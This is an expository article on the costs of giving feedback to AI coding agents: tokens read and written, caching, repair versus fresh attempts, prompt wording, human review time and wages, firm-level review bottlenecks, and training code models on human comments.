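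Domain expertise isn't always enough, however. *Can AI Agents Help Robotic Engineers?* (2026) reports two days of trials at a company. On the second day, only the developer with the most AI experience finished any tasks with the agent, while the most experienced robotics engineer finished none. With so few people, this could be chance, and the developers completed far more tasks without the agent on both days (14 of 21, versus 4 of 21 with it). Still, some of the failures with the agent came from difficulty explaining the task to it, which deep knowledge of robotics didn't prevent.

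The best evidence would come from measuring domain expertise and programming skill separately in the same people and then testing their code. *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage* (2026) comes closest. Its harder task was to write a secure login with the OAuth standard. Ten of 22 participants produced working code without GitHub Copilot, and 20 of 22 did so with it. Participants with more general programming experience tended to produce more working code, as did those with earlier experience of the tools for the task. But knowing a login standard is technical knowledge, so the trial doesn't show how an accountant with no programming experience would compare with an engineer who knows nothing about accounting.

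## What feedback costs in tokens

At Claude Fable 5.2's prices, reading a forty-word comment once costs about 0.04 cents. Generating the 3,200 words of output that followed the average expert prompt in Anthropic's records would cost 17 cents, about 400 times as much.

The comment is also a small part of what the model reads. Weinberger and Hozez (2026), in *Prompt-Induced Waste in Coding Agents*, measured the standing instructions and tool descriptions that two coding agents, Pi and Claude Code, send to the model with even a trivial request. Pi sent 1,147 to 1,642 tokens, and Claude Code sent 15,983 to 20,330. The user's prompt made up less than 5% of the model's input in Pi and less than 1% in Claude Code. Doubling the length of a comment therefore adds almost nothing to the bill directly, and the number of further rounds of work affects the bill much more.

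### How reading adds up over a session

*The Devil Is in the Interface* (2026) defines an agent's input cost as the sum of everything sent to the model over all its calls. Repeated text is counted every time because the model processes its context again for each output.

Suppose a session starts with a context of C tokens, and each turn adds g tokens of comments, code and test results. The model reads C tokens in the first turn, C + g in the second, C + 2g in the third, and C + (n − 1)g in the nth. The total for n turns is

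nC + g(1 + 2 + … + (n − 1)) = nC + gn(n − 1)/2.

With C = 20,000 and g = 5,000, the model reads 200,000 + 225,000 = 425,000 tokens over ten turns and 80,000 + 30,000 = 110,000 over four. A comment that lets the model finish in four turns instead of ten therefore saves 315,000 tokens. A 400-word comment, read in all four turns, adds only about 2,100 tokens.

The model reads more tokens with each turn, from 20,000 in the first to 65,000 in the tenth. Going from ten turns to twenty would more than triple the total, from 425,000 tokens to 1,350,000.

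The formula counts one model call per turn. For an agent, which calls the model many times in reply to one comment, n should be the number of calls. The formula also assumes that the context grows steadily and that nothing is removed from it. Some agents shorten their history when it gets long, which reduces the total.

### What caching changes

A cache makes most of this rereading cheap. In the ten-turn session, 65,000 of the tokens read are new and cost the full price, and the other 360,000 come from the cache at a fortieth of that price. The table uses Claude Fable 5.2's prices per million tokens ($8 for reading, $0.20 from the cache and $40 for writing) and assumes that the model writes 1,000 of the 5,000 tokens added each turn.

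| | Ten turns | Four turns | Saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens read | 425,000 | 110,000 | 315,000 |
| Cost of reading without a cache | $3.400 | $0.880 | $2.520 |
| Cost of reading with a cache | $0.592 | $0.295 | $0.297 |
| Cost of writing | $0.400 | $0.160 | $0.240 |

Caching reduces the saving on reading from $2.52 to about 30 cents. Most of the remaining cost comes from new text that the model reads or writes. A good comment still saves money, mainly because the agent opens fewer files, runs fewer tests and writes less code.

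The kind of token that costs the most differs between models. Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, found that cached text was the largest cost for Claude Sonnet 4.5 at every stage of a task because there was so much of it. Smékal (2026), in *Can your AI agent be cheaper?*, used Kimi K3, an open model, and found that output made up 2.7% of the tokens but 51.1% of the cost.

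In the experiments by Weinberger and Hozez, caching cut the bill by about 61% for open models and by 69% to 75% for Claude Sonnet 5. It didn't change what the agents did, but it wasn't fully reliable, since one model received no cached text through one of the agents for three days.

Cached text expires, so the commenter's speed can affect the bill. Anthropic charges 1.25 times the normal input price to store text for five minutes, a surcharge the table leaves out, and twice the normal price to store it for an hour. If an expert spends twenty minutes studying the code before commenting, the five-minute cache may have expired. Reading a context of 65,000 tokens would then cost 52 cents instead of about 1 cent. A wrong diagnosis that sends the agent through several more rounds would still cost much more.

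### How much agents use in practice

Bai and colleagues ran eight models from 2025 on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problem reports from open-source projects, with tests to check each fix. Each model attempted each problem four times without human help. On average, a run used about 1,200 times as many tokens as a multi-turn chat about code, but the chats were different and usually smaller jobs, so the ratio doesn't compare the two on the same work. Most of the difference came from input tokens. When text accumulates at a steady rate, total input grows with the square of the number of steps, as in the formula above, although the researchers call the growth exponential.

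Token use varies widely around the averages. The problem that used the most tokens took about 7 million more than the one that used the fewest. Even when a model repeated the same problem, its highest token count was typically twice its lowest, and occasionally up to 30 times as high. Someone who comments once and then sees a run that uses few tokens can't tell whether the comment helped.

More expensive runs weren't reliably more successful. When Bai and colleagues ranked each model's four runs on a problem by cost, the success rate rose slightly from the cheapest run to the next and then levelled off. In the expensive runs, the agents more often reopened and re-edited the same files.

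A task's token use is also hard to predict. Professional developers had estimated how long each problem would take a person. Of the problems they expected to take under 15 minutes, 6.7% used more tokens than the average problem they expected to take over an hour. The models' predictions of their own token use were usually too low, and their correlation with actual use never exceeded 0.39.

Failed runs take a large share of the budget. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *TokenEconomizer*, examined 60 agent runs and found that the 10 failures accounted for 32% of the spending. A person who stopped the agent whenever an error repeated would have ended most of the successful runs, because 36 of those 50 runs also repeated an error at some point.

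Li and colleagues built a controller that intervenes more cautiously. When a run looks stuck, a language model reviews the recent steps. If the review confirms that the agent is stuck, the controller first tells it to try another approach, and normally stops the run only if the problem continues. Combined with short notes about the project and the removal of unused tools, the controller cut average costs by 18.4% to 30.9% with similar success rates. These figures don't show how much of the saving came from redirecting the agent. An expert who notices the problem in time could also redirect the agent, for example by telling it that it is editing the wrong file.

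The choice of agent can affect token use more than any feedback comment. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (2026) compares agents that run on the same models. OpenCode used about 40 times as many tokens per solved task as Goose, while pass rates differed by at most 8 percentage points.

### Feedback compared with fresh attempts

Feedback is worth its tokens only if it works better than using them on fresh attempts. Weinberger and Hozez compare methods by cost per successful task, which is the average cost of an attempt divided by its chance of success. Suppose a fresh attempt uses 100,000 tokens and succeeds 30% of the time. A success then takes 100,000 / 0.3, or about 333,000 tokens on average. A retry after a comment might use 150,000 tokens, because the model also reads the failed program and the comment. It would have to succeed more than 45% of the time to use fewer tokens per success.

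This calculation assumes that every fresh attempt has the same chance of success. If the accountant never mentioned the rule about refunds, each fresh attempt will probably contain the same mistake, and a comment that states the rule will help more than any number of new attempts.

In 2023, Olausson and colleagues compared repairs with fresh attempts, using models that repaired their own code and are all now far behind the best. They tested GPT-4 on 300 problems from APPS. With ten first attempts and one repair of each, up to 20 programs in total, it solved 1.05 times as many problems as with 20 fresh attempts. With two first attempts and ten repairs of each, up to 22 programs, it solved only 0.97 times as many as with 22 fresh attempts. More first attempts made it more likely that at least one program was close enough to correct for a repair to work.

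Those ratios compare equal numbers of programs, which favours repair because they don't count the explanation the model writes for each fault. The researchers therefore defined a second measure, pass@t, as the expected share of problems solved at the expected number of tokens written, including programs and explanations. If two methods each solve 60% of problems, one that writes 3,000 tokens per problem is better than one that writes 4,000. The overall pattern stayed the same under pass@t. Repair did somewhat worse when the attempts came one after another, as they do when a person works with a chat assistant. But pass@t leaves out the tokens that the model reads, so it understates how many tokens repair uses.

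When GPT-4 explained the faults in GPT-3.5's programs, 11.5% of repairs on APPS passed, compared with 4.7% when GPT-3.5 explained them itself. GPT-4's explanations also made repair better than fresh attempts at every budget, although the comparison ignores the higher price of GPT-4's tokens. The same researchers' experiment with human comments didn't compare repair with fresh attempts, so it doesn't show whether repair using those comments would also do better.

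#### Newer comparisons

In *Try Again, Don't Look Back*, Verma (2026) tested three small open models from 2024 on 378 short Python problems, with up to eight retries. The smallest model solved 74.9% of problems when it started over on each retry and 68.8% when it saw its failed program and the test results. Starting over used about half as many output tokens. The largest model solved 82.0% when it started over and 81.0% with the feedback. Showing the test results gave no measurable improvement over saying only that the program was wrong.

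Verma attributes this to anchoring, which here means that a model stays close to a program it has just seen. After seeing their failed program, the models wrote a nearly identical one in 33% to 68% of retries, compared with 2% to 14% of fresh attempts. This suggests that the user could combine the two methods by adding the advice to the original request and starting again without the failed program, though Verma did not test this.

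*How Many Tries Does It Take?* (Arimbur, 2026) found better results for repair with somewhat stronger models. Given up to five attempts on HumanEval, Llama 3.3 70B solved 93.3% of problems when it used error messages to repair its code and 90.9% when it made fresh attempts. Qwen3 32B solved 92.7% either way. Repair also used 11% to 54% fewer tokens than fresh attempts across the four models.

Repair's token savings may come from how Arimbur counted. Repair stopped as soon as a program passed, but the totals for fresh attempts appear to include all five programs for every problem. For Qwen3, that is 820 programs and 223,000 tokens, or about 270 tokens each. Repair used 225 programs and 102,000 tokens. If fresh attempts had also stopped at the first success and needed about as many programs as repair, they would have used about 60,000 tokens. In Verma's experiment, where both methods stopped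 at the first success, fresh attempts used fewer tokens for all three models.

The clearest evidence that guidance helps at an equal token budget comes from agents that write programs to control robots. In *Rethinking Self-Repair in Code-as-Policy Agents* (2026), short prepared guidance helped the agents recover from 85.3% of 252 failures within five retries, compared with 68.3% for fresh attempts. With a limit of 5,000 tokens, input and output combined, guidance still led by 14.7 points. But a fixed template for the task and guidance meant for a different kind of failure each worked about as well as guidance chosen for the particular failure. The benefit may have come from general advice about the task, which an expert could write once, rather than from a diagnosis of each error.

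Agents that work on large projects also have to explore the project again with each fresh attempt. *SWE-Replay* (2026) describes a method that reuses earlier attempts. The method cost up to 17.4% less than repeated fresh attempts and solved more problems. A comment in an existing session has a similar advantage, since the agent has already found and read the relevant files.

### When clearer instructions lower the cost

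The 2026 experiments on wording mostly varied the first request rather than comments on finished code, but they still show which kinds of information reduce an agent's work.

Smékal took five problems from SWE-bench Verified and described each one in twelve ways. Kimi K3 attempted every version 15 times at each of three levels of thinking effort, for 2,700 runs in total. The full descriptions averaged about 675 tokens and included requirements, unusual cases and examples of correct behaviour. The shortest averaged about 126 tokens and kept little more than a user story, which is a few sentences about what someone needs and why.

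Cutting the full description down to the user story raised the cost by an average of 29.7%. The increase ranged from 13% on one problem to 115% on another, and with only five problems the average is uncertain (90% interval: 5.1% to 58.7%). The share of runs that solved the problem hardly changed, so the cost per solved task rose by roughly the same amount. Compared with the user story alone, the full description added about 550 tokens but cut the cost by 23%.

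Removing most individual parts of the description, such as the list of requirements or the criteria for success, made no measurable difference to the number of steps the agent took. Removing the concrete examples increased it by 7.0%. For the accountant's script, such an example might read, "Given a sale in March and a refund in April, the report subtracts the refund from March." The examples mattered most when the model did little thinking. Removing them increased the number of steps by 20.1% at the lowest effort and 2.1% at the highest.

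On four of the five problems, the version that used the fewest tokens at low effort was the raw output of the failing test, which a novice could paste in as easily as an expert. But that output already contained the expected result, because the benchmark's authors had written the test. Smékal also tried giving the agent the complete solution, which used between 5% and 19% as many tokens as the full description. An expert who can dictate the fix will save the most tokens, but only after doing most of the work.

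Kimi K3 solved four of the five problems in at least 98% of runs, so the experiment can't show whether clearer descriptions help agents solve problems they would otherwise fail. Smékal had a language model draft the descriptions and then edited them by hand, so they may be clearer than what a busy engineer would write.

### When instructions add work without adding success

Weinberger and Hozez, who work for the company PointFive, tested 18 ways of wording the same requests. They registered their hypotheses and measures before seeing any results, and checked the main findings on eight tasks they had set aside. The main experiment covers 4,644 runs by six open models and Claude Sonnet 5 on 24 small tasks. The table shows how many reasoning tokens (those a model writes while working out what to do) the open models used, relative to the number they used for a precise request.

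| Change to the request | Reasoning tokens |
|---|---|
| Compare several approaches, then use the best | 2.4 to 7.4 times as many |
| Wrong hint about where the fault is | 2.6 times |
| Think very deeply | 1.6 to 2.2 times |
| Be absolutely certain | 1.3 to 1.9 times |
| Vague request to "improve the situation" | 1.4 times |
| Irrelevant background | about the same |
| The same requirements stated twice | about the same |

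When asked for several approaches, as a careful senior engineer might ask, the models typically worked out about three additional solutions and discarded them. They succeeded 95.2% of the time, compared with 96.5% for the precise request. Demands for certainty led the models to recheck facts they had already established. In Claude Code, this wording made Claude Sonnet 5 produce about four times as much output and raised the cost per successful task to 2.7 times normal, before any discount for caching.

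The wrong hint pointed to the test files, but the fault was elsewhere. Exact fault locations, by contrast, reduced token use in the experiment by Shi and colleagues. Someone who is only guessing where the fault is may save tokens by leaving the guess out. The vague request also led to the lowest success rate in the experiment, 83%. Splitting one request over two messages increased token use by about 31%.

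Instructions to work efficiently had mixed results. One version told the agent to start with the failing test, make the smallest sufficient change and stop when the tests passed. It did no harm on clear tasks, and one model, GLM-5.2, used about half as many reasoning tokens. But on a task with an ambiguous description, three of five runs failed hidden tests, compared with none of five for the ordinary request. The agent had stopped without reading a file containing the missing requirements. An expert who knew about that file could have prevented the failures by naming it.

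These tasks involved fewer than four files each, and the models nearly always solved them, so better wording could hardly raise the success rate. The experiment didn't include large design decisions, for which comparing several approaches might be worthwhile.

On harder tasks, users can also pay for more thinking instead of writing a better comment. In a separate test, Weinberger and Hozez gave two models 25 difficult problems from SWE-bench Verified. Claude Sonnet 5 solved 12 at low effort, at $1.76 per solved problem, and 19 at high effort, at $2.32 per solved problem, so each of the seven additional solutions cost about $3.30. Claude Opus 5 solved 17 at low effort, at $0.75 per solved problem, and 16 at the highest effort, at $3.62. When more thinking doesn't solve more problems, as with Opus 5, the money may be better spent on a comment that supplies missing information.

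## What feedback costs in human time and money

Claude Fable 5.2's output after an average expert prompt costs about 17 cents to generate. If a person earning the average American wage spends a minute and a half on that prompt, their time costs about five times as much. Both costs can be far higher, since agent runs can be long and useful comments can take much more time.

### Four kinds of work behind a comment

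Suppose an agent has written the accountant's sales report, and the total for March is wrong. Someone who wants the agent to fix it may have to do four things:

- read the code, or at least run the program and look at the report
- find the fault, which is that the program books refunds in the month they were paid
- write the comment
- check that the new version is right and that nothing else has changed

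In an invented example, an engineer might spend five minutes reading the code, four finding the fault, one writing a comment and two checking the repair, for a total of 12 minutes. Writing takes the least time, so a shorter comment saves little time. If the repair fails twice and the engineer repeats the diagnosis, comment and check each time, the total rises to 26 minutes. The accountant might need only three minutes, because she can spot the misplaced refund in the report without opening the code.

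Coding agents have given users more to read. At 240 words a minute, reading the 3,200 words that follow an average expert prompt would take more than 13 minutes, so most users presumably skim the output or check only the result.

### Ninety-six seconds per comment

Wang and colleagues estimated in *MINT* that their annotators took 96 seconds on average to comment on one turn, a figure other researchers have reused. At US wages, they priced 100 comments at $90. Comments from GPT-4 cost about 7% as much. Testing one model on all 586 tasks cost about $100, which implies roughly 1,600 GPT-4 comments at 6 cents each.

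The 96 seconds cover reading, finding the fault and writing the feedback, but not checking the next answer, which the benchmark did automatically. The person giving feedback also had little to read, because each conversation had to fit into 4,096 tokens, or about 3,000 words.

Olausson and colleagues asked participants to spend about 12 minutes on each faulty program, more than seven times as long as in *MINT*. The resulting comments beat GPT-4's, while the quicker ones in *MINT* only matched GPT-4's. If the extra time explains the difference, a model can most easily replace the comments that people write quickly.

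### The price of 15,905 comments

Han and colleagues used the 96-second figure to compare simulated comments with human ones in *ConvCodeWorld*. Their most expensive case was CodeLlama 7B, which solved so few problems that it needed 15,905 comments. GPT-4o read 26.4 million tokens and produced 5.5 million to write them. This cost about $215, or 1.4 cents per comment, at 2024 prices of $5 per million tokens read and $15 per million produced.

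At 96 seconds each, 15,905 human comments take 424 hours. Han and colleagues multiplied that time by $35.04, the average hourly wage in the American private sector, to get about $14,792. (Their inputs give about $14,860, but the difference is too small to matter.) A human comment therefore costs about 93 cents, and a GPT-4o comment costs about 1.5% of that.

The estimate of the model's cost is fairly reliable. At Claude Fable 5.2's prices, the same tokens would cost $431, or 2.7 cents per comment, although a current model might use more tokens for thinking. The estimate of the human cost is much less certain, for two reasons.

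The average wage covers everyone on a private payroll, and experienced programmers usually earn more. METR (2026) paid the experienced open-source developers in its first productivity trial $150 an hour and offered $50 in its second, to recruit more widely. These payments were for taking part in research, so they only roughly indicate what a company would pay for code review. A company also pays for benefits, equipment and taxes.

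The cost also depends on the time per comment, because a human expert without the reference solution would have to find the fault first. The table shows what the 15,905 comments would cost at different wages, at either 96 seconds or 12 minutes per comment.

| Hourly pay | 96 seconds per comment | 12 minutes per comment |
|---|---|---|
| $35.04 | $14,860 ($0.93 each) | $111,500 ($7.01 each) |
| $50 | $21,200 ($1.33 each) | $159,000 ($10 each) |
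| $150 | $63,600 ($4 each) | $477,000 ($30 each) |

The highest estimate is 32 times the lowest, so "1.5% of the cost of human comments" could just as well be 0.05%. The $215 also excludes the cost of writing a correct program for each of the 1,140 problems, which GPT-4o needed to write its expert comments. Outside a benchmark, writing those programs would usually cost more than the comments.

### Cost per solved problem

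An expert's comment costs more than a novice's but should succeed more often. To compare them, add the cost of the person's time to the cost of the tokens the comment sets off, and divide by the chance that the comment leads to correct code:

cost per solved problem = (hours × wage + tokens × price) / chance of success.

This is Weinberger and Hozez's cost per successful task with human time added. If each attempt has the same chance p of success whatever happened before, a success takes 1/p attempts on average. The hours should include checking, which someone has to do whether or not the repair worked.

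In an invented example, a novice's comment costs $1 and leads to correct code 10% of the time, while an expert's costs $5 and does so 40% of the time.

| Tokens per attempt | Novice: cost per solved problem | Expert: cost per solved problem |
|---|---|---|
| $0.50 | ($1 + $0.50) / 0.1 = $15 | ($5 + $0.50) / 0.4 = $13.75 |
| $2.00 | ($1 + $2) / 0.1 = $30 | ($5 + $2) / 0.4 = $17.50 |

Higher token prices favor the expert, because the novice needs ten attempts where the expert needs two and a half. If tokens were free, the novice would cost $10 and the expert $12.50. The two cost the same when each attempt uses 33 cents of tokens. When tokens cost far more than the comments, the expert's total approaches a quarter of the novice's.

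The $5 estimate for an expert's comment is optimistic, because at $150 an hour it covers only two minutes. That may be enough for an engineer who already knows the code. If the engineer needs 12 minutes, the comment costs $30. With 50 cents of tokens per attempt, each solved problem then costs $76.25, about five times the novice's $15. At that rate, the expert is cheaper only if each attempt costs more than $8.67 on top of the comment. Small fixes rarely use that much in tokens, but a long agent run might.

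The expert could also fix the code directly. At $150 an hour, $13.75 buys five and a half minutes of the expert's time. If the expert can correct the line and test it in five minutes, commenting costs more, even at the favourable price of $5 per comment.

### When the formula misleads

Repeated comments on the same problem are not independent. In Han and colleagues' results, GPT-4o solved 50.8% of the problems without feedback and 64.2% after one expert comment, so the comment fixed about 27% of the faulty programs. If every later comment had worked equally often, GPT-4o would have solved about 98% after ten rounds, but it solved 82.3%. The easier problems are solved in the early rounds, so later comments go to harder ones.

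A fixed limit of ten rounds is expensive. The 17.7% of problems that GPT-4o never solved, about 202, received about 2,000 expert comments. Expert feedback led to correct programs for about 359 other problems. The unsuccessful comments would have cost nearly $1,900 at 93 cents each, or about $60,000 at $30 each. Someone paying for expert time would probably do better to give up on a problem, or change the approach, well before the tenth comment.

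A novice's chance of success can also be zero. If the accountant's intern doesn't know the rule about refunds, no number of $1 comments will produce the right report.

The formula also assumes that the person can tell when the problem is solved. Suppose one in five of the programs a novice accepts is still wrong, and each costs $50 to fix later. This raises the novice's average cost per accepted program from $15 to $25, which is no longer close to the expert's. For payroll or security code, the later cost could be thousands of dollars.

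Wages can misstate the cost of a reviewer's time. If only one engineer understands the billing system, an hour of reviewing takes that engineer away from other work, which may be worth more to the company than the hour's wage. An accountant who must check a report before signing it spends little extra time commenting on what she finds.

### How long experienced developers take with AI

Studies of whole tasks include all the human work, even the parts that are often overlooked. The best known is METR's randomised trial from the first half of 2025. Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding* reproduces its abstract. Sixteen developers completed 246 tasks in mature projects on which they had worked for an average of five years. METR randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI. When AI was allowed, the developers mostly used Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, models that today's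 agents far surpass.

Tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI, about 71 minutes instead of 60. Yet the developers believed afterwards that AI had made them about 20% faster. People are evidently poor judges of how long they spend directing and correcting a model, so it is better to use timed work in the cost formula than times recalled from memory.

These developers had the strongest kind of expertise, knowledge of the particular code, and that may be why they were slower. Someone who can make a change almost as fast as they can describe it saves little time by describing it to a model, and still has to check the result.

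METR started a second experiment in August 2025 with newer tools and 57 developers, but more and more developers declined to take part because they didn't want to do any tasks without AI. If AI helps those developers most, their absence makes the measured benefit too small. In February 2026, METR called the data an unreliable signal.

The data can still be used cautiously. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) estimates that AI made the developers 6% faster overall and 12% faster on tasks they had expected it to shorten substantially. The largest speedup for any one developer was 25%. Developers could partly predict where AI would help, so those who refused to work without it may well have had good reason. METR thought AI was probably speeding developers up more in early 2026 than a year before, but called its data "only very weak evidence"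 of how much (quoted in Birchtree's *An update from the study that said devs were actually slower with coding agents*). Agents have improved a good deal since then, so even the 12% estimate is probably out of date.

### More code, and more of it waiting for review

In a company, a colleague of the person who directs the agent often reviews its pull requests. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, measured how this review work changes when firms adopt coding agents. Their data come from Jellyfish, whose software tracks the work of engineering teams, and include code changes, calendars and task tickets. Because firms adopted agents at different times, the economists could compare early adopters with firms that had not yet adopted them.

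The paper came out in August 2026 and covers 718 firms up to March. A November update covers 720,542 developers at 655 firms, according to Software Architektur im Stream's *Produktivität mit KI* (2026), and its data run to August. The table combines figures from the August paper with others from it that Slashdot's *AI Coding Agents Generate More Code, But Not More Software* (2026) reports. The November figures come from Woodruff's *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News* (2026).

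| Change after firms adopted agents | August version | November version |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | +30% | +44% |
| Pull requests | +23% | +35.7% |
| Finished tasks | no significant change | +13.7% (borderline) |
| Length of the review process | +49% | +56.1% |
| Comments per pull request | +35% | +38.6% |

The August version became known for showing that agents produce more code but not more software. It ruled out an increase in finished tasks above 12%. With five more months of data, the estimate is 13.7%, so firms probably now finish more work, though the increase is still much smaller than the growth in code.

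In the November figures, pull requests rose by 35.7% and comments on each rose by 38.6%, so reviewers and their tools wrote about 88% more comments in total, or roughly 65% more per finished task. The economists estimate that labour spent on coding fell by 22.7% while labour spent on review rose by 43.4%. By this estimate, a firm saves working time overall only if it used to spend at least 1.9 hours coding for every hour of review. Many firms probably did, but they save much less time overall than they save on coding.

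Much of the longer review process was spent waiting. Pull requests waited 59.9% longer for a reviewer to begin, and the review itself took 58.5% longer. That second increase probably includes waiting too, because if reviewers had worked 58.5% longer on each of 35.7% more pull requests, review labour would have more than doubled.

Firms can't easily shorten the queue by hiring, because 82.8% of reviews came from people who already knew the code. If firms had picked reviewers at random, the share would have been 17.2%. AI tools wrote only 23.3% of review comments in the August data, although about 80% of firms used such tools. In Chen and Stratton's model, if review stays as slow as it is, output rises by 57.8% by 2031 and then levels off. If review speeds up as fast as coding does, output rises by 341.4%. These five-year simulations depend heavily on their assumptions.

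The extra review doesn't seem to be wasted. Bug reports per developer didn't change significantly, even though more code came in and reviewers sent back a larger share of it. After seeing these results, the software writer Woodruff withdrew a claim he had made a few days earlier that most teams approve AI code without reading it. He adds that firms that pay to analyse their engineering are probably more disciplined than most, and that the paper has no data on outages.

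The cost of each attempt should also include the reviewer's time. Suppose a colleague paid $50 an hour spends ten minutes reviewing every version the agent produces. Each attempt then costs $8.33 for review and $0.50 for tokens, plus the cost of the comment. The total per solved problem is about $98 with the novice's $1 comment, $35 with the expert's $5 comment, and $97 with the careful 12-minute, $30 comment. The $30 comment looked five times too expensive when review time was left out, but with review time included it costs about the same per solved problem as the novice's.

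Other data also show gains shrinking between writing code and delivering it. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. After developers moved from autocomplete through interactive agents to autonomous ones, they saved 180% more changes than before. The number of projects rose by only 50%, and the increase was down to 30% later in the process. Demirer told MIT Sloan that companies should look at where people spend too much of their time and see whether AI can help there.

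Companies that sell analytics software report larger effects. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) cites 2025 data from one of them, Faros AI, on over 10,000 developers. Teams that used AI heavily merged 98% more pull requests, each 154% larger on average, and review time per pull request rose by 91%. They therefore had about five times as much code to review and spent about a quarter less time reviewing each line. But these teams chose to use AI heavily, and they may have differed in other ways from the teams that didn't.

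### Are reviewers becoming less careful?

Reviewers with too much to read might start to skim. There are signs of this on public projects, but coding agents may not be the cause. *Does Working with AI Agents Change How Developers Code, Test, and Review?* (Awan, 2026) followed 669 developers in 103 projects before and after they began working with agents. The developers' reviews became faster, less detailed and more permissive.

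Awan also followed 228 developers in projects without any agent activity, and their reviews changed in the same way. Subtracting their change from the change among agent users leaves little that adopting agents could explain, through complacency or otherwise. But the comparison developers may have used AI privately or reviewed AI code elsewhere, so AI use in general could still have made reviews worse in both groups.

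One large difference remained in pull request descriptions, which grew by 76.8% more among agent users, perhaps because agents write them. A good description can save a reviewer some work in reading the code, but a long one also takes longer to read. Testing improved slightly, and the amount of coding stayed about the same.

Reviews became quicker on these public projects but slower in the firms that Chen and Stratton studied. The reviewers and their incentives differ. A company pays its reviewers and has to deal with the faults they miss, whereas many reviewers on public projects are volunteers who can spend less time on each change when more changes arrive.

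The choice of agent also affects the reviewer's workload. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) compares pull requests from five agents in popular public projects. GitHub Copilot's each took several human reviews. Claude Code's were about eight times the median size of the others and waited longer for a first review. For some agents, automatic reviews outnumbered human ones. The agents differed more from one another than they did, as a group, from people. The best agent did twice as well as the baseline, and the worst did 31% worse, when measured by the odds that a project later undoes a change. A team that measures how much time and money review takes with one agent should measure again when it switches to another.

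## Human comments as training data for code models

A comment made during a task helps only with that task. If the developer of a code model trains it on the comment instead, the developer does that work once, and every later user may get better code without commenting.

In an invented example, a developer spends $4,000 on comments, and training on them raises the share of requests that the model gets right by 10 percentage points. The cost of each additional correct program is

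cost of the comments / (number of later requests × improvement).

After 1,000 requests, the training cost per solved problem is $4,000 / (1,000 × 0.10) = $40. After a million requests, it is 4 cents. The expert in the earlier cost example charged $12.50 per solved problem, excluding token costs, so training becomes cheaper than the expert after 3,200 requests.

The formula leaves out the cost of the training itself and assumes that later requests resemble the ones people commented on. A comment about how one company books refunds, for example, would improve few other users' programs. The benefit also ends when the developer replaces the model.

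### How imitation learning from language feedback works

Chen, Scheurer and colleagues tested this kind of training in 2023 with CodeGen-Mono 6.1B, the outdated model that wrote the three-smallest-numbers function. They used MBPP, a set of 974 Python problems for beginners with three tests each, and called their method imitation learning from language feedback:

1. The model writes 30 programs for each problem. The researchers select the problems for which every program fails.
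2. A person picks a failed program that looks easy to correct and writes one to four sentences about what is wrong and how to fix it.
3. A second copy of the model, trained to apply comments, reads the problem, the failed program and the comment, and writes 30 repairs.
4. The researchers run the tests and keep one passing repair per problem.
5. They train the original model to write that repaired program from the problem description alone.

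In the last step, the model would receive only the request to add the three smallest positive numbers, without the failed program or the comment. Training would make it more likely to write the version that excludes zero and negative numbers.

The second copy of CodeGen needed its own training because the original model could barely use comments. Only 2.0% of the original model's repairs passed when it was given a comment about the program it was repairing, and 0.4% passed when the comment was about a different program. The copy was trained on 44 examples, each with a human-written comment and corrected program. It then attempted repairs for 128 other problems. On average, 19% of its repairs passed, and it repaired 78 of the 128 at least once. Those 78 repairs became the training data for the final model.

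The researchers also justify the method mathematically. An ideal model would write each program x with a probability proportional to exp(βR(x)), where R is 1 if the program passes the tests and 0 if it fails, and β sets how much more likely a passing program is than a failing one. Training requires examples of this ideal model's output. The real model can't supply them for problems it always fails, but comments and repairs can.

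### What 122 comments achieved

The table shows results on 100 problems that the researchers kept out of the training data. InstructGPT wrote its comments and repairs after seeing one or two worked examples.

| Training data | pass@1 | pass@10 |
|---|---|---|
| No additional training | 26% | 59% |
| The dataset's own solutions | 22% | 63% |
| InstructGPT's comments and repairs, one example | 19% | 55% |
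| InstructGPT's comments and repairs, two examples | 25% | 59% |
| Corrected programs written by people | 33% | 68% |
| Repairs based on human comments | 36% | 68% |

The dataset's own solutions were also correct, but training on them lowered pass@1. The researchers suggest that more of these solutions than repairs had a low probability under the model, so learning from them required larger changes to its parameters. A repair keeps most of the model's own program and changes the faulty part.

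The difference between 36% and 33% is about three problems, too few to conclude that the second model's repairs were better training data than people's corrections. But if the repairs are just as good, people can write only comments and leave the corrections to a model.

InstructGPT's data did worse than data based on human comments, even when the researchers had InstructGPT comment on up to 200 problems. Since InstructGPT wrote both the comments and the repairs, the result doesn't show whether the comments or the repairs were the problem. The researchers expected the gap between human and model comments to narrow as models improved.

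Each human sample took 27 minutes and cost $23 on average, or about $51 an hour. Each sample includes both a comment and a corrected program, so a comment alone should cost less. The fastest tenth of the samples took 4 minutes or less, and the slowest tenth took 43 minutes or more.

The paper counts 122 comments, made up of the 44 that trained the second model and the 78 that led to a passing repair. It leaves out the 50 comments on problems that the second model never repaired, which bring the total to 172. At $23 each, the 172 comments cost $3,956, close to the $4,000 in the invented example.

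Human comments addressed more bugs than InstructGPT's and were longer, averaging 69 words compared with 24. In 14% of cases, InstructGPT's comments identified nothing to correct, although every program had failed. Human comments more often pointed out formatting errors, such as a result in the wrong form (36%, compared with 14% for InstructGPT).

Repairs passed less often when a comment covered many bugs, so the researchers suggest having the model fix one bug at a time. The experiment used only one small model from 2022 and 100 short test problems, and this weakness may be particular to that model. The results show that a few comments can be efficient training data, but not how much they would add to a current model.

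### What each kind of feedback teaches

Developers can also train on test results, preferences between two programs, or corrected programs. The four kinds of feedback compare as follows for the three-smallest-numbers function.

| Feedback | Example | What the model still has to work out | Human work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test result | Fails for 5, −2, 8, 0, 1 | The cause and the repair | Writing the tests once |
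| Preference | Program B is better than program A | Why B is better | Reading and comparing two programs |
| Comment | Disregard negatives and zero | The new code | Finding the fault and explaining it |
| Corrected program | The same program with a filter added | Why the old version was wrong | Finding the fault, editing and testing |

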